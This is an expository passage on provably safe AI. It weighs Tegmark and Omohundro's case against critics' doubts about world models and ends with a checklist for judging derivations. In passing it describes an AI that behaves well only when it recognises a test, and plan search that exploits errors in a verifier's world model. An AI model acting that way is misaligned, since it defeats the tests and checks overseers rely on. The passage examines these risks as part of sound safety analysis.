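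The case for proving that an AI system is safe rests on the weaknesses of testing. A proof can cover situations that are too rare to appear in tests, and a system can't pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test. People also don't need to understand how a capable AI found a plan, because checking a proof is much easier than finding a proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the strongest claim of this kind in 2023, when they called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

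Critics doubt that the proofs can establish enough about the real world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about AI's effects on it. Harm is also hard to define precisely. For example, a proof that a system will never release any toxin on a list doesn't cover toxins missing from the list.

The risk from an error in the world model can easily exceed the certified risk. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important, and a 10 percent chance of disaster in that case, the total risk is about one in 1,000. The 10 percent may be too low if the AI searches for plans that pass the verifier, because the search may favour plans that exploit errors in the model.

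Supporters can reply that the system should watch for events that contradict the world model and switch to a simpler, safer controller when they occur. They can also start with narrow tasks, such as proving how a program uses memory. That proof needs a model of the processor, which engineers can specify and test. Proving that a chatbot won't manipulate anyone needs a model of people, which is harder to specify and test. The approach is therefore most convincing where designers can make the assumptions true, as with potential-based reward shaping, but Tegmark and Omohundro's claim extends well beyond such cases.

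### Questions to ask of a derivation

Before relying on a derivation, a researcher should ask:

- Which assumptions does the proof need, and can anyone check them in the system that people will actually use? Kwa and colleagues could measure the tails of real reward models, but not whether the errors were independent of true value.
- Will training push the system towards situations where an assumption fails? An error that is harmless on average may be the first thing an optimiser finds.
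- Is the guarantee strong enough to matter at practical settings? TRPO's wasn't.
- What would the method still do wrong if the theorem held perfectly? A policy that stays close to its reference can still pursue a bad reward.
- Does the theory predict something that an experiment could contradict, and has anyone run that experiment? Benzing's test of the exact natural gradient is a good model, because it checked the explanation as well as the final score.
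- Did the derivation come before the results, or did someone look for it afterwards?
- With equal tuning, does a simpler method do as well?
- If the method failed in use, how would anyone find out? If the answer is that they probably wouldn't, the researcher needs stronger evidence for the assumptions and tests designed to break them.
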